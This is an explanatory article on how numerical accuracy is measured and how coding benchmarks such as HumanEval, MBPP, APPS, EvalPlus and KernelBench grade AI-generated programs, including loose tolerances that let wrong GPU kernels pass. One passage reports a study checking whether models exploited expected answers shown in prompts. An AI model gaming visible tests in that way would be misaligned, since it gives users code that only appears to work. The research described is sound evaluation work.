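# Unit-test benchmarks and the accuracy of generated numerical code

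## What it means for a numerical program to be accurate

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary English. Researchers compare their coding ability using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking each answer. The best-known coding benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, run the generated program on chosen inputs and count it as correct if all the outputs are as expected. This is a sensible way to mark a program that sorts a list of names, since the list is either in order or it isn't. Numerical programs, which compute quantities such as the temperature of a reactor wall or the path of a satellite, are harder to mark. Their answers are almost always slightly wrong, so it matters how wrong they are and on which inputs.

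A passed test shows only that a program agreed with the expected answer at the chosen inputs, to within the chosen tolerance. Extending that result to other inputs requires further argument. For example, if a program is known to compute a quadratic polynomial, exact agreement at three points is enough to determine its values everywhere else. Without that knowledge, the same three results don't establish whether the program is correct at any other point. Benchmarks designed for numerical work have the same limit. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 models on finite element code, which computes how structures bend and move by dividing them into small pieces. They defined success as agreement with a reference program on a predefined set of inputs, and they warn that a program can run and give plausible output while still carrying out the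 wrong computation.

### Tests and oracles

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer or property. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of checking that a multiplication function returns 6 when given 2 and 3. This test has two separable parts, the call with 2 and 3 and the comparison with 6.

A test oracle is whatever supplies the expected answer or decides that an output is right. For small multiplications, the oracle is anyone who knows the times tables. For heat flow through an engine block, it may be another program, a published table or a laboratory measurement. Because any of these can be wrong, Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, defines an oracle only as a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed. An oracle can mislead the tester by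 passing a wrong program (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false rejection).

### Measuring the error

Take a cup of coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C. Newton's law of cooling makes the rate of cooling proportional to the gap between cup and room:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20), with k = 0.1 per minute.

This equation has an exact solution, T = 20 + 70e^(−0.1t), which gives 45.75 °C after ten minutes. Most practical equations have no such formula, so programs approximate the solution. The simplest approach, Euler's method, calculates the current rate of cooling, assumes it stays constant for a whole step, updates the temperature, and repeats. With one-minute steps, the coffee loses 0.1 × 70 = 7 degrees in the first minute and 0.1 × 63 = 6.3 degrees in the second, and the program gives 44.41 °C after ten minutes.

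The absolute error is the distance between the computed answer u and the true answer v, |u − v|, here 1.34 degrees. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the size of the true answer, |u − v| / |v|, here 2.9%. Relative error is usually more informative, because an error of one metre is excellent for the distance to the Moon but useless for the width of a door. However, it depends on where the scale puts zero. If the same two temperatures are converted to kelvins, where zero lies 273 degrees lower, the relative error drops to 0.4%, even though the absolute error is unchanged. Relative error is undefined when the true answer is zero.

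Many programs return a whole curve or field of numbers. A common way to boil the errors down to one figure is the relative L2 error:

√( Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² ) / √( Σ vᵢ² )

Each uᵢ is a computed value and each vᵢ is the true value at the same point. Over the ten minute marks of the coffee calculation, the relative L2 error is 1.7%, lower than the 2.9% at the end because the early values are more accurate. Averaging can hide a large error at a single point. If a field has the value 1 at ten thousand grid points and a program is off by 0.5 at one of them, the relative L2 error is only 0.5%. That point may be the one that matters to someone calculating the peak stress in a bracket.

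All of these need the true answer. The residual doesn't, which is why programs so often report it: put the computed answer back into the equation and see by how much the two sides fail to match. A small residual is easily mistaken for a small error. Consider

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. The values x = 2, y = 0 satisfy the first equation exactly and miss the second by 0.0001, yet each is off by 1. A test that checked only the residual, with a tolerance of 0.001, would pass this answer.

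### Where the error comes from

*Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (von Neumann and Goldstine, 1947) calls a numerical solution "meaningless, unless there is an estimate of the total error". It lists four sources of error: the mathematical model, the measured data that go into it, the replacement of infinite or continuous mathematics by finitely many steps, and the rounding of each arithmetic operation. For judging programs, it helps to split the third source in two, because cutting time into steps and stopping a repeated calculation early cause different errors with different remedies. The coffee example will include all of these sources except faulty data.

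Suppose a thermometer in the real cup reads 41 °C after ten minutes because Newton's law is the wrong model and omits the heat carried off by steam. The exact solution of the equation, 45.75, is then almost five degrees too high. The crude Euler answer of 44.41 is closer to the reading because its numerical error also lowers the temperature. Solving the equation more accurately would therefore move the program's answer further from the measurement.

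**Discretization error** is the price of replacing continuous time by finite steps. With steps of a tenth of a minute the Euler program gives 45.62, and with steps of a hundredth, 45.74. The error falls from 1.34 degrees to 0.13 and then 0.013. (How fast the error ought to fall, a method's order of accuracy, is the basis of a powerful kind of test.)

**Unfinished iteration** causes error when a program stops repeating a calculation before the answer settles. This can happen with the backward Euler method, which uses the rate of cooling at the end of each step, so the new temperature appears on both sides of its own formula. For the first minute, the formula is T = 90 − 0.1(T − 20). This can be solved by hand, but for complicated equations a program usually guesses T, puts the guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as a better guess, and repeats. Starting from 90, the guesses are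 83, 83.7 and 83.63, approaching 83.636. A program that stops after two rounds reports 83.7, an error of about 0.06 degrees on top of any error from the step size. Running a few more rounds would reveal this error because the answer would change.

**Rounding error** arises because computers store numbers with finitely many digits. If a program keeps temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree and takes steps of a thousandth of a minute, the first step should cool the coffee by 0.007 degrees, to 89.993. The program rounds that to 90.0, so the coffee never cools. The same thing happens in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven digits, once the steps are shorter than roughly half a millionth of a minute. Finer steps therefore reduce discretization error only up to a point, after which rounding error dominates. The loss can be considerable in bigger calculations. Von Neumann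 and Goldstine estimated that inverting a matrix with 150 rows would usually lose up to 12 decimal digits of the precision carried, though they said that this bound was cautious and that a probabilistic treatment would have improved it by several digits.

### Conditioning and stability

A computed answer can be badly off because of the problem or because of the method. Conditioning measures how strongly the true answer changes when the input changes slightly. It is a property of the problem, so a better program cannot change it. The coffee problem is well conditioned, because starting the coffee one degree hotter makes it 0.37 degrees hotter after ten minutes. The pair of equations above is badly conditioned, because changing 2.0001 to 2.0000 on the right-hand side moves the exact solution from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

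Numerical analysts look at how much the input would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right (the backward error), rather than how far the computed answer is from the true one (the forward error). The wrong answer (2, 0) has a tiny backward error because it exactly solves a problem that differs in the fourth decimal place. Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. For the pair of equations, the condition number is about 40,000, so more than four digits of accuracy can be lost. Higham adds that if the backward error is no bigger than the uncertainty in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect. A test that demands ten correct digits on a badly conditioned input may therefore reject a program that has done everything right.

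Stability, by contrast, is a property of the method. In *What is Numerical Stability?*, Higham (2020) calls an algorithm backward stable if it always produces a small backward error. More loosely, a method that advances step by step is stable if it does not amplify small errors. Euler's method on the coffee multiplies the gap to room temperature by 1 − 0.1h at each step of h minutes. For one-minute steps the factor is 0.9 and the gap shrinks, as it should. For 25-minute steps it is −1.5, and the computed coffee goes from 90 °C to −85, then 177.5, then −216, although the problem is as well conditioned as before. Backward Euler with the same long steps gives 40 °C after 25 minutes, where the true value is 25.7, so it is stable but still inaccurate. On equations known as stiff, methods like Euler's need extremely small steps to avoid instability.

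Shorter steps do not always help, either. Von Neumann and Goldstine drew attention to a result about wave equations that Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy proved in 1928. Even when the equation is stable, its step-by-step approximation can be unstable however small the steps in time and space, unless the spacing in space is at least the wave speed times the time step. Shrinking both steps in the wrong proportion therefore leaves the approximation unstable, and a test suite that uses a safe proportion will not reveal the problem.

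### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate air flow or structures distinguish verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those equations are the right ones for the real system. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* notes that most dictionaries treat the two words as synonyms, but gives them distinct technical meanings. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes verification as comparison with known solutions and validation as comparison with experimental data. It summarizes verification as mainly a matter of mathematics and validation as mainly a matter of physics.

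Comparing 44.41 with 45.75 is verification, while comparing either number with the thermometer's reading of 41 is validation. Verification should come first because, as the cup showed, a discretization error can cancel part of a modelling error and make a poor program look well validated. In a borderline case that often arises with generated code, the program solves a different equation from the one stated in the task, perhaps because of a wrong sign. This is a verification failure because the program was supposed to solve the stated equation, whether or not that equation describes anything real.

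### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

The problem of checking numerical output predates language models. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* challenged the assumption that a tester always has an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer would take an extraordinary amount of time. Much scientific software fits this description because people write it to find answers they don't have. Weyuker offered partial remedies. A tester can run the program on inputs simple enough to solve by hand, though errors tend to occur in the complicated cases. A tester can also reject absurd answers, but this doesn't catch wrong answers that look plausible. Or a second team can write the program independently, and the tester can compare the two versions' outputs.

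That last remedy is expensive, and scientists have seldom tried it on large programs. The oil industry had done so by accident, because companies that turn seismic echoes into pictures of underground rock had each written their own Fortran software in commercial secrecy, largely from the same published mathematics. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) knew of about 15 such packages and compared nine of them on the same data.

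*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a main sequence of fourteen published algorithms, each taking the previous one's output as its input. All packages were compared after each algorithm. A 46-page document fixed the order of processing and the value of every setting a user could choose. Twenty more algorithms, with details particular to each company, ran as side branches. After the first step, which only read the data from tape and converted the number format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, the limit of their 32-bit arithmetic. By the fourth comparison point, the spread was around 8%. Between the sixth and tenth, where the heavy computation happens, it reached 30 to 100%. At the point where a geologist would look at the picture, it was again around 100%, and agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one. Averaged over the sequence, disagreement grew by about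 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

These figures make the software look slightly better than it was, because Hatton and Roberts had first corrected for shifts of one or two samples in time, a sign of the common programming error of being off by one when numbering the entries of an array. The side branches, whose specifications were vaguer, disagreed two to seven times as much as the main sequence.

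The evidence suggests that software faults, rather than rounding differences, caused the discrepancies between the packages. Seismic processing includes large, badly conditioned systems of equations and very noisy data, which could amplify harmless rounding differences. But moving a single package to a different computer and compiler should then have had a similar effect, and an earlier study of that kind had found agreement to four figures. The researchers also reported discrepancies to a package's developers several times. Each time the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. These faults had been in the packages for some time, although every participating company had a quality system and a written testing policy. Hatton notes in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that placing a gas well reliably takes three significant figures, whereas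 the packages delivered one or two.

The comparison could not show which package was right. The results drew closer together as faults were removed, but Hatton admits that nobody could say what they were converging on, because the rock is out of reach and even drilling disturbs it. Even full agreement would not have proved the results correct. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of a set of independently written programs, and many of the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, one of the common causes was a poor understanding of the finite precision of floating-point numbers.

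More recent comparisons have had similar results. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a 2019 study in which Mashkoor Malik and colleagues compared five programs that map the sea floor from sonar echoes. Maps that different programs make from the same data often differ by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in echo power. Malik and colleagues traced some of the differences to how the programs calculate and others to their scientific assumptions.

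## How HumanEval, MBPP and APPS grade a program

Nobody could tell which seismic package was right because the rock was out of sight. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem by setting tasks whose answers people already know or can easily check. HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, which all appeared in 2021, consist mainly of such tasks, and few of the tasks resemble scientific computing. Task 32 of HumanEval comes close, because the program has to find a root of a polynomial, a value of x at which the polynomial equals zero.

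### From prompt to score

A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a Python file that the model has to complete. PANOPTES's *calib·HumanEval/32* reproduces the prompt for the root-finder. It contains a finished function that evaluates a polynomial from a list of its coefficients, followed by the first line of an unfinished function and a description of what that function should do. The list must have an even number of coefficients, which makes the highest power of x odd and guarantees that the curve crosses zero somewhere. The prompt includes two examples, both rounded to two decimals, which give −0.5 as the root of 1 + 2x and 1.0 as a root of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

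Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and generated 200 programs per task. They ran these in a sandbox, which keeps a program from altering the host computer or reaching the network, because generated programs are often wrong and public code is known to include malicious software. OpenAI's grading software, *human-eval*, ships with the line that executes the programs disabled, so that users read a safety warning before enabling it. An example run in the instructions tests 32,800 programs, 200 for each of the 164 tasks, in about 16 minutes.

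The software records each program as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". A program that fails one test gets the same mark as one that crashes. The software also doesn't record how close a passing answer was to the exact value, so a root correct to ten digits and a root correct to two get the same mark if both pass.

The last step turns these marks into a score. Suppose a model writes 10 root-finders and 3 of them pass. Its pass@1, the chance that a single program passes, is 3/10. For pass@5, imagine drawing 5 of the 10 programs at random. There are 252 possible draws, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the chance of getting at least one passing program is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. In general, if c out of n programs pass,

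pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark score is the average of this over all tasks.

Chen and colleagues show that treating the 30% pass rate as exact, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, produces a biased estimate. They also warn that calculating their own formula directly is numerically unstable. With n = 200 and k = 100, its denominator has 59 digits. Their code instead multiplies a series of simple fractions. In the 30% example, these are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, whose product is again 21/252.

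The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one program per task and 70.2% with 100. But a high pass@100 is useful only to someone who has the tests, because they are needed to find the program that works. Chen and colleagues compared choosing with and without the tests on an improved version of the model, Codex-S. Using the tests to choose among 100 programs, they found that it solved 77.5% of the tasks. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Someone computing a quantity that nobody has computed before also has to choose without tests.

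### Where the tasks and tests came from

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the 164 HumanEval tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to most published programming puzzles. They compare some of the tasks to simple software interview questions. Each task has 7.7 tests on average.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is larger and easier than HumanEval. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Google crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short description, a working function and three tests. The prompt includes the three tests, so it shows the model the expected answers. Austin and colleagues checked whether models exploited this and found that programs usually passed further tests too.

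They also found that many of the tasks were unclear, so they inspected, edited and pruned them down to a set of 426. On 100 tasks in both versions, one model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, so unclear questions evidently caused some of the earlier failures.

APPS is by far the largest of the three. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from programming websites such as Codeforces, Kattis and Codewars, along with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions. Half the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half averages 21.2 tests per problem, though some have only two.

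Two tests are not many when the answer is just YES or NO. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand every problem with two or three tests that GPT-Neo, one of their models, had passed. Of the 12 programs that passed two tests, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three. They divide the 8 by the nearly 900 problems with two tests to get a false-positive rate below 1%. This is a fair estimate of how much false passes affect the overall score of a model that solved very few problems. But for judging whether a passing program is correct, the relevant rate is the share of passes that were wrong, which was two thirds for problems with two tests.

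APPS reports two scores. Strict accuracy is the share of problems on which a program passes every test, and the test case average is the average share of tests passed. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed an average of 14.7% of tests but solved only 3.9% of problems. The test case average doesn't measure the size of numerical errors. A program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 90% even if it is off by a factor of a thousand on the tenth, while a program that is slightly off on all ten scores zero.

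### How the tests compare decimals

Most of these tasks don't involve calculating decimals. Of the first 38 tasks in HumanEval, four calculate a decimal number. The rest handle text, lists, whole numbers or yes-or-no answers, or return decimals from their input.

In the copy of the tests on Hugging Face, HumanEval has no single rule for comparing decimal answers, and the rule seems to have been chosen separately for each task. Task 2 is to return the part of a number after the decimal point. For 3.5 the test requires exactly 0.5, which is safe because binary arithmetic stores both numbers exactly. For 1.33 it accepts anything within 0.000001 of 0.33, because the obvious one-line program returns 0.33000000000000007. Task 4, which computes the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean, uses the same tolerance throughout. Task 21 stretches a list so that its smallest number becomes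 0 and its largest 1, and its test requires exact equality. This causes little trouble because the expected answers are numbers like 0.25 and 0.75, which a computer can store without rounding.

Calculation is more common in MBPP. Austin and colleagues labelled 100 random tasks and found that 58 were mathematical, giving the volume of a sphere as an example. The tests are Python assert statements, and the ones printed in the paper compare answers by exact equality. For a sphere, the result of an exact comparison would depend on the order of multiplication. With a radius of 10 and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, a program that multiplies 4/3 by π and then by 1,000 returns 4188.790204786391, while a program that multiplies π by 1,000 and then by 4/3 returns 4188.79020478639. Both are correct to 15 digits, but a test that required exact equality with one would reject the other.

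Austin and colleagues found a cruder version of this in their own data. In some tasks, the crowdworker's function truncated its decimal result to a whole number, and the tests compared whole numbers. Such a test would pass a program that calculated 4188.01 and dropped the decimals, but fail one that returned the correct 4188.79. They treated these cases as defects when they edited the dataset.

For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues count a test as passed when the program's output equals the expected output. Their formula includes no tolerance, so whether a decimal answer passes depends on how the testing software compares outputs. The websites that supplied the problems each had their own judging system, and the APPS software merges features of several. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that their tests never reject a correct program, because so many people have used them on the original sites.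 That assumption could fail for decimals if a site accepted any answer within a stated distance of the expected one and the merged software is stricter.

### The root-finder

Tests for HumanEval's root-finder cannot sensibly compare its output with a stored answer, because the description allows the program to return any root. For (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), a test with a stored answer of 1 would reject a correct 2 or 3. The natural alternative is to check the residual, which here is the polynomial's value at the program's answer.

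The Python test builds 100 random polynomials with 2, 4, 6 or 8 coefficients, each a whole number from −10 to 10. It starts the random-number generator from a fixed seed, so every program is tested on the same 100. A Rust translation of the task, posted on GitHub, draws its polynomials the same way but without the fixed seed. Its only condition for passing is that the polynomial's absolute value at the program's answer is less than 0.001.

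How much accuracy this guarantees depends on the polynomial. For 1 + 2x, an error of e in the root produces a residual of 2e, so an answer that passes lies within 0.0005 of the true root. The polynomial (x − 1)³, or x³ − 3x² + 3x − 1, has four coefficients of the permitted size, and its only root is x = 1. For this polynomial, an error of e in the root produces a residual of e³. The answer 1.099 leaves a residual of 0.00097 and passes, although it is off by almost 0.1.

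Making the limit ten times stricter only cuts the accepted error roughly in half. With a limit of 0.0001, an answer off by 0.046 would still pass, and with 0.000001 the accepted error would still be almost 0.01.

The Rust version's reference program shows that this can happen without deliberate cheating. It uses Newton's method, which repeatedly moves to the point where the curve's tangent line crosses zero, and it stops once the residual is no more than 0.000001. On (x − 1)³, starting from 0, each step removes a third of the remaining error, and the program stops after twelve steps and returns 0.9923. The exact root is 1, so the answer is off by about 0.008 and is not correct to six decimals, even though the residual is below one millionth.

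The original Python reference program finds an interval over which the polynomial changes sign and keeps halving it until it is narrower than 0.0000000001. It still can't be relied on for ten correct digits here, because within about 0.00001 of the root, (x − 1)³ is so small that rounding errors in evaluating it can flip its sign and send the search the wrong way. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in ordinary arithmetic because the triple root is badly conditioned, but an error of 0.1 is ten thousand times larger than 0.00001.

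The same limit can also be far too strict. Consider

x⁷ + 10x⁶ − 10x⁵ + 10x⁴ − 10x³ + 10x² − 10x + 10

whose only real root is very close to −11. The curve is so steep there that an error of one billionth in x changes the polynomial's value by about 0.002. An answer with that tiny error fails the test, while 1.099 passes as a root of (x − 1)³.

The Rust test would draw (x − 1)³ about once in 4,000 runs. Most random polynomials cross zero at a moderate slope, where a small residual does mean a small error, so it would be unfair to conclude that many of the root-finders that passed HumanEval are bad. But passing does not bound the error for polynomials a user might supply later, and repeated or nearly repeated roots do occur in real work.

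### What EvalPlus added

The best-known attempt to strengthen HumanEval left the comparison largely alone and added inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus and used it to produce HumanEval+, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. (The 9.6 differs from Chen and colleagues' 7.7 at least partly because it counts every random input in a few tasks that have over 100.)

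For each task, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the reference program and had it generate about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then altered these automatically to make around 1,000 more, for instance by repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a text. The expected answers came from reference programs that Liu and colleagues had rewritten and tested, because 18 of the original 164 were defective. One of the defective programs, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that no HumanEval test had detected.

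The added inputs caught many wrong programs. One, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep the order. The short lists in HumanEval's tests happened to come out in the right order. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved with one program per task.

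| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| StarCoder (15B) | 34.1 | 29.3 |

Across 26 models and several values of k, scores fell by up to 28.9%. Some rankings also changed. Both CodeLlama models beat ChatGPT on the new tests, but neither had on the original ones.

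The gain is smaller for numerical programs. Liu and colleagues compare outputs exactly by default, and for decimals they accept the absolute difference that HumanEval specifies for the task, or 0.000001 where it specifies none. (An absolute tolerance also has problems that depend on the size of the answer.) So the additional tests mostly apply the old standard of accuracy to more inputs. Under the Rust version's rule, a root-finder that stops as soon as the residual drops below 0.001 would pass whether it was tested on a hundred polynomials or a million, even though its answer for (x − 1)³ could be off by nearly 0.1.

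Another limitation is that EvalPlus alters numbers by adding or subtracting 1. A sphere of radius 10 leads to spheres of radius 9 and 11, which exercise the formula in much the same way. Numerical programs tend to go wrong on inputs that are extremely small, extremely large or almost equal to each other, and steps of 1 will rarely reach these unless ChatGPT's starting inputs were already close. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of inputs matters more than their number. They selected about 16 tests per task that together catch most of the errors the full set catches, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on these, close to its 76.2% on the full set.

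### What the suites were built to measure

The design fits the suites' purpose, which was to test whether a model could turn an ordinary description into a short working program. Exact agreement is the right standard for a program that reverses a word or counts vowels. The suites' makers described the result as functional correctness and did not offer it as a measure of numerical accuracy.

Running the programs was also a large improvement on earlier practice. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording borrowed from machine translation. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-Neo's BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, even though it solved fewer of them. A resemblance score would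 be especially bad for numerical code, where one wrong sign barely changes the text but ruins the answer. Chen and colleagues' main argument for tests was that human programmers judge code the same way. This is true of numerical programmers too, though they need to choose inputs and tolerances more carefully than someone testing a function that counts vowels.

Misreadings come more from how people describe the scores. IBM's explainer *What is HumanEval?* (Caballar and Stryker, 2026) describes the benchmark as validating that code is "both accurate and functions as intended". That is a reasonable way to describe passing the tests in everyday English, but a numerical analyst would take "accurate" to mean that someone had measured the error.

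### The suites in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. Klu's *humaneval benchmark*, a software vendor's glossary entry, describes it as saturated as of October 2026 and says that the EvalPlus leaderboard has had no new results since late 2024. If developers of leading models still report HumanEval scores at all, they report them only for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They emphasize newer tests such as LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. The 2021 results, in which Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval and GPT-Neo about 1% of APPS, are now only of historical interest.

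Researchers still find the suites convenient for comparing methods. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares prompt styles by pass@1 on HumanEval+, with one program generated deterministically per task. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests.

Current models can also prove that their programs for these tasks are correct, which is much harder. The CLEVER benchmark restates 161 HumanEval problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model has to write a formal specification of the task, show that it is equivalent to a human-written one, write the program, and prove that the program satisfies the specification. In CLEVER's original evaluation in 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for 1 of the 161 problems. In *Isomorphism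 Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to three AI agents, and the best completed 59. The best success rate was 96.2% when they counted only problems with sound premises and did not require the specification to match the human-written one.

A proof of this kind covers every input that the specification allows, which no number of tests can do. But it only shows that the program meets the specification, which can be wrong just as a test oracle can. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings.

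## How tolerances decide whether two answers agree

Two correct programs calculated the volume of the same sphere, and their answers differed in the last digit. A test for exact equality would have failed one of them. This happens because computers store most decimals only approximately. The stored version of 0.1 is slightly more than a tenth, and the excess can show up in a sum. *Floating Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, shows that 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 does not equal 0.3. Rounding each number to one decimal before adding doesn't help, because the computer stores the rounded number as the same approximation.

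The order of the additions also affects the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, so two correct GPU programs will often add in different orders and produce results that differ in the last digits. Tests therefore have to allow small differences, and someone has to choose the largest difference to accept.

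### The usual rule

Most numerical tests in Python accept a computed answer a for an expected answer b when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. In NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, the defaults are rtol = 0.00001 and atol = 0.00000001. NumPy's `isclose` applies the rule to each number in an array, and `allclose` passes only if every number passes.

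The relative part makes the allowance grow with the answer. For the sphere's volume of 4188.79, it comes to about 0.04. The absolute part covers answers at or near zero, where the relative part shrinks to almost nothing. The sine of π is exactly zero, but a 64-bit program returns about 0.00000000000000012 because it can't store π exactly. A purely relative test would reject that result. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal had this problem in their study of generated GPU programs, discussed below. They divided errors by the size of the answer, substituting 10⁻¹² for any answer smaller than that, which made three correct programs appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

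The absolute part also causes problems when all the answers are small. NumPy's documentation includes a warning that the default tolerances treat 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close. If these are thicknesses in metres, the test treats a one-nanometre coating and a two-nanometre coating as equal.

Swapping a and b can also change the result, because the relative allowance depends only on b. With rtol = 0.1 and atol = 0, a computed 9 passes against an expected 10, but a computed 10 fails against an expected 9.

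### A softmax made of zeros

KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows how badly an absolute tolerance can fail. It tests whether language models can write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the calculations inside an AI model. Each task supplies a reference program written with the PyTorch library, and the language model must write a faster one that gives the same output. KernelBench runs both on five random inputs and compares the results using PyTorch's version of the rule above.

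The benchmark originally set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. It now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit arithmetic and keeps 0.01 for the two common 16-bit formats. Because of the order in which it passes the two outputs to PyTorch, the relative tolerance scales with the generated output rather than the reference output. At 1% this makes little difference, except that a generated output of zero has to pass on the absolute tolerance alone.

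In one task, the tolerances are so loose that an output of all zeros passes. The task is to compute a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025, and an output of zeros is off by about that much at each entry. The 32-bit tolerance is about 40 times larger than this error, and the 16-bit tolerance is about 4,000 times larger.

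Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked whether an output of all zeros would pass the first 60 KernelBench tasks. It would pass four with the 16-bit tolerance and two with the 32-bit tolerance. They then found two wrong softmax kernels among their own generated kernels, which they had tested in 16-bit arithmetic.

One of these cut each list into chunks of 1,024 entries and computed a separate softmax for each chunk, so the shares in a full list added up to 384 instead of 1. Each share was 384 times too large on average but still only about 0.001, well below the tolerance of 0.01. The program would have failed the 32-bit tolerance of 0.0001. KernelBench scored it as correct and 1.741 times as fast as the baseline, and for two days the researchers believed it was their best result. The other program filled in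 only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283 times. The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed checks that don't depend on how large the output values are. One is the relative L2 error, with a limit of 2%. By this measure, an output of all zeros is off by 100%, however small the right answers are. Another check tests a property that the answer must have, such as softmax outputs adding up to 1. The two wrong programs had sums of 384 and 0.0026.

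The problem is easy to recreate by accident. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks, the largest correct output in one of them was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. They then rescaled the inputs so that the largest correct output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### Planting faults to measure a check

Two wrong programs show that the check can fail, but not how often. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Checker* with mutation analysis, a method from the 1970s in which researchers plant small faults in correct programs and count how many the tests catch. They started with correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and used automatic rules to generate 10,303 altered programs, each with one small change, such as a plus replaced with a minus.

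Some altered programs didn't compile, and others did the same work as before in a different order, so Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they had found an input on which the altered program failed and the correct one passed. That left 7,384 faults. KernelBench's five random inputs, with both tolerances at 0.01, missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%. The share missed varied widely with the kind of fault.

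| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes of an array swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | ties broken the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | last items of a list skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | sum kept in 16-bit numbers | 78.6% |

Some of these misses come from the test inputs rather than the tolerance. KernelBench draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, so a program that fails to replace negative numbers with zero still gives the right answer on every one of them. More inputs from the same range, or a stricter tolerance, would never reveal this fault. Precision faults are missed mainly because their errors fall within the tolerance. Du and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 throughout, so the current 32-bit setting should catch more of these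 faults.

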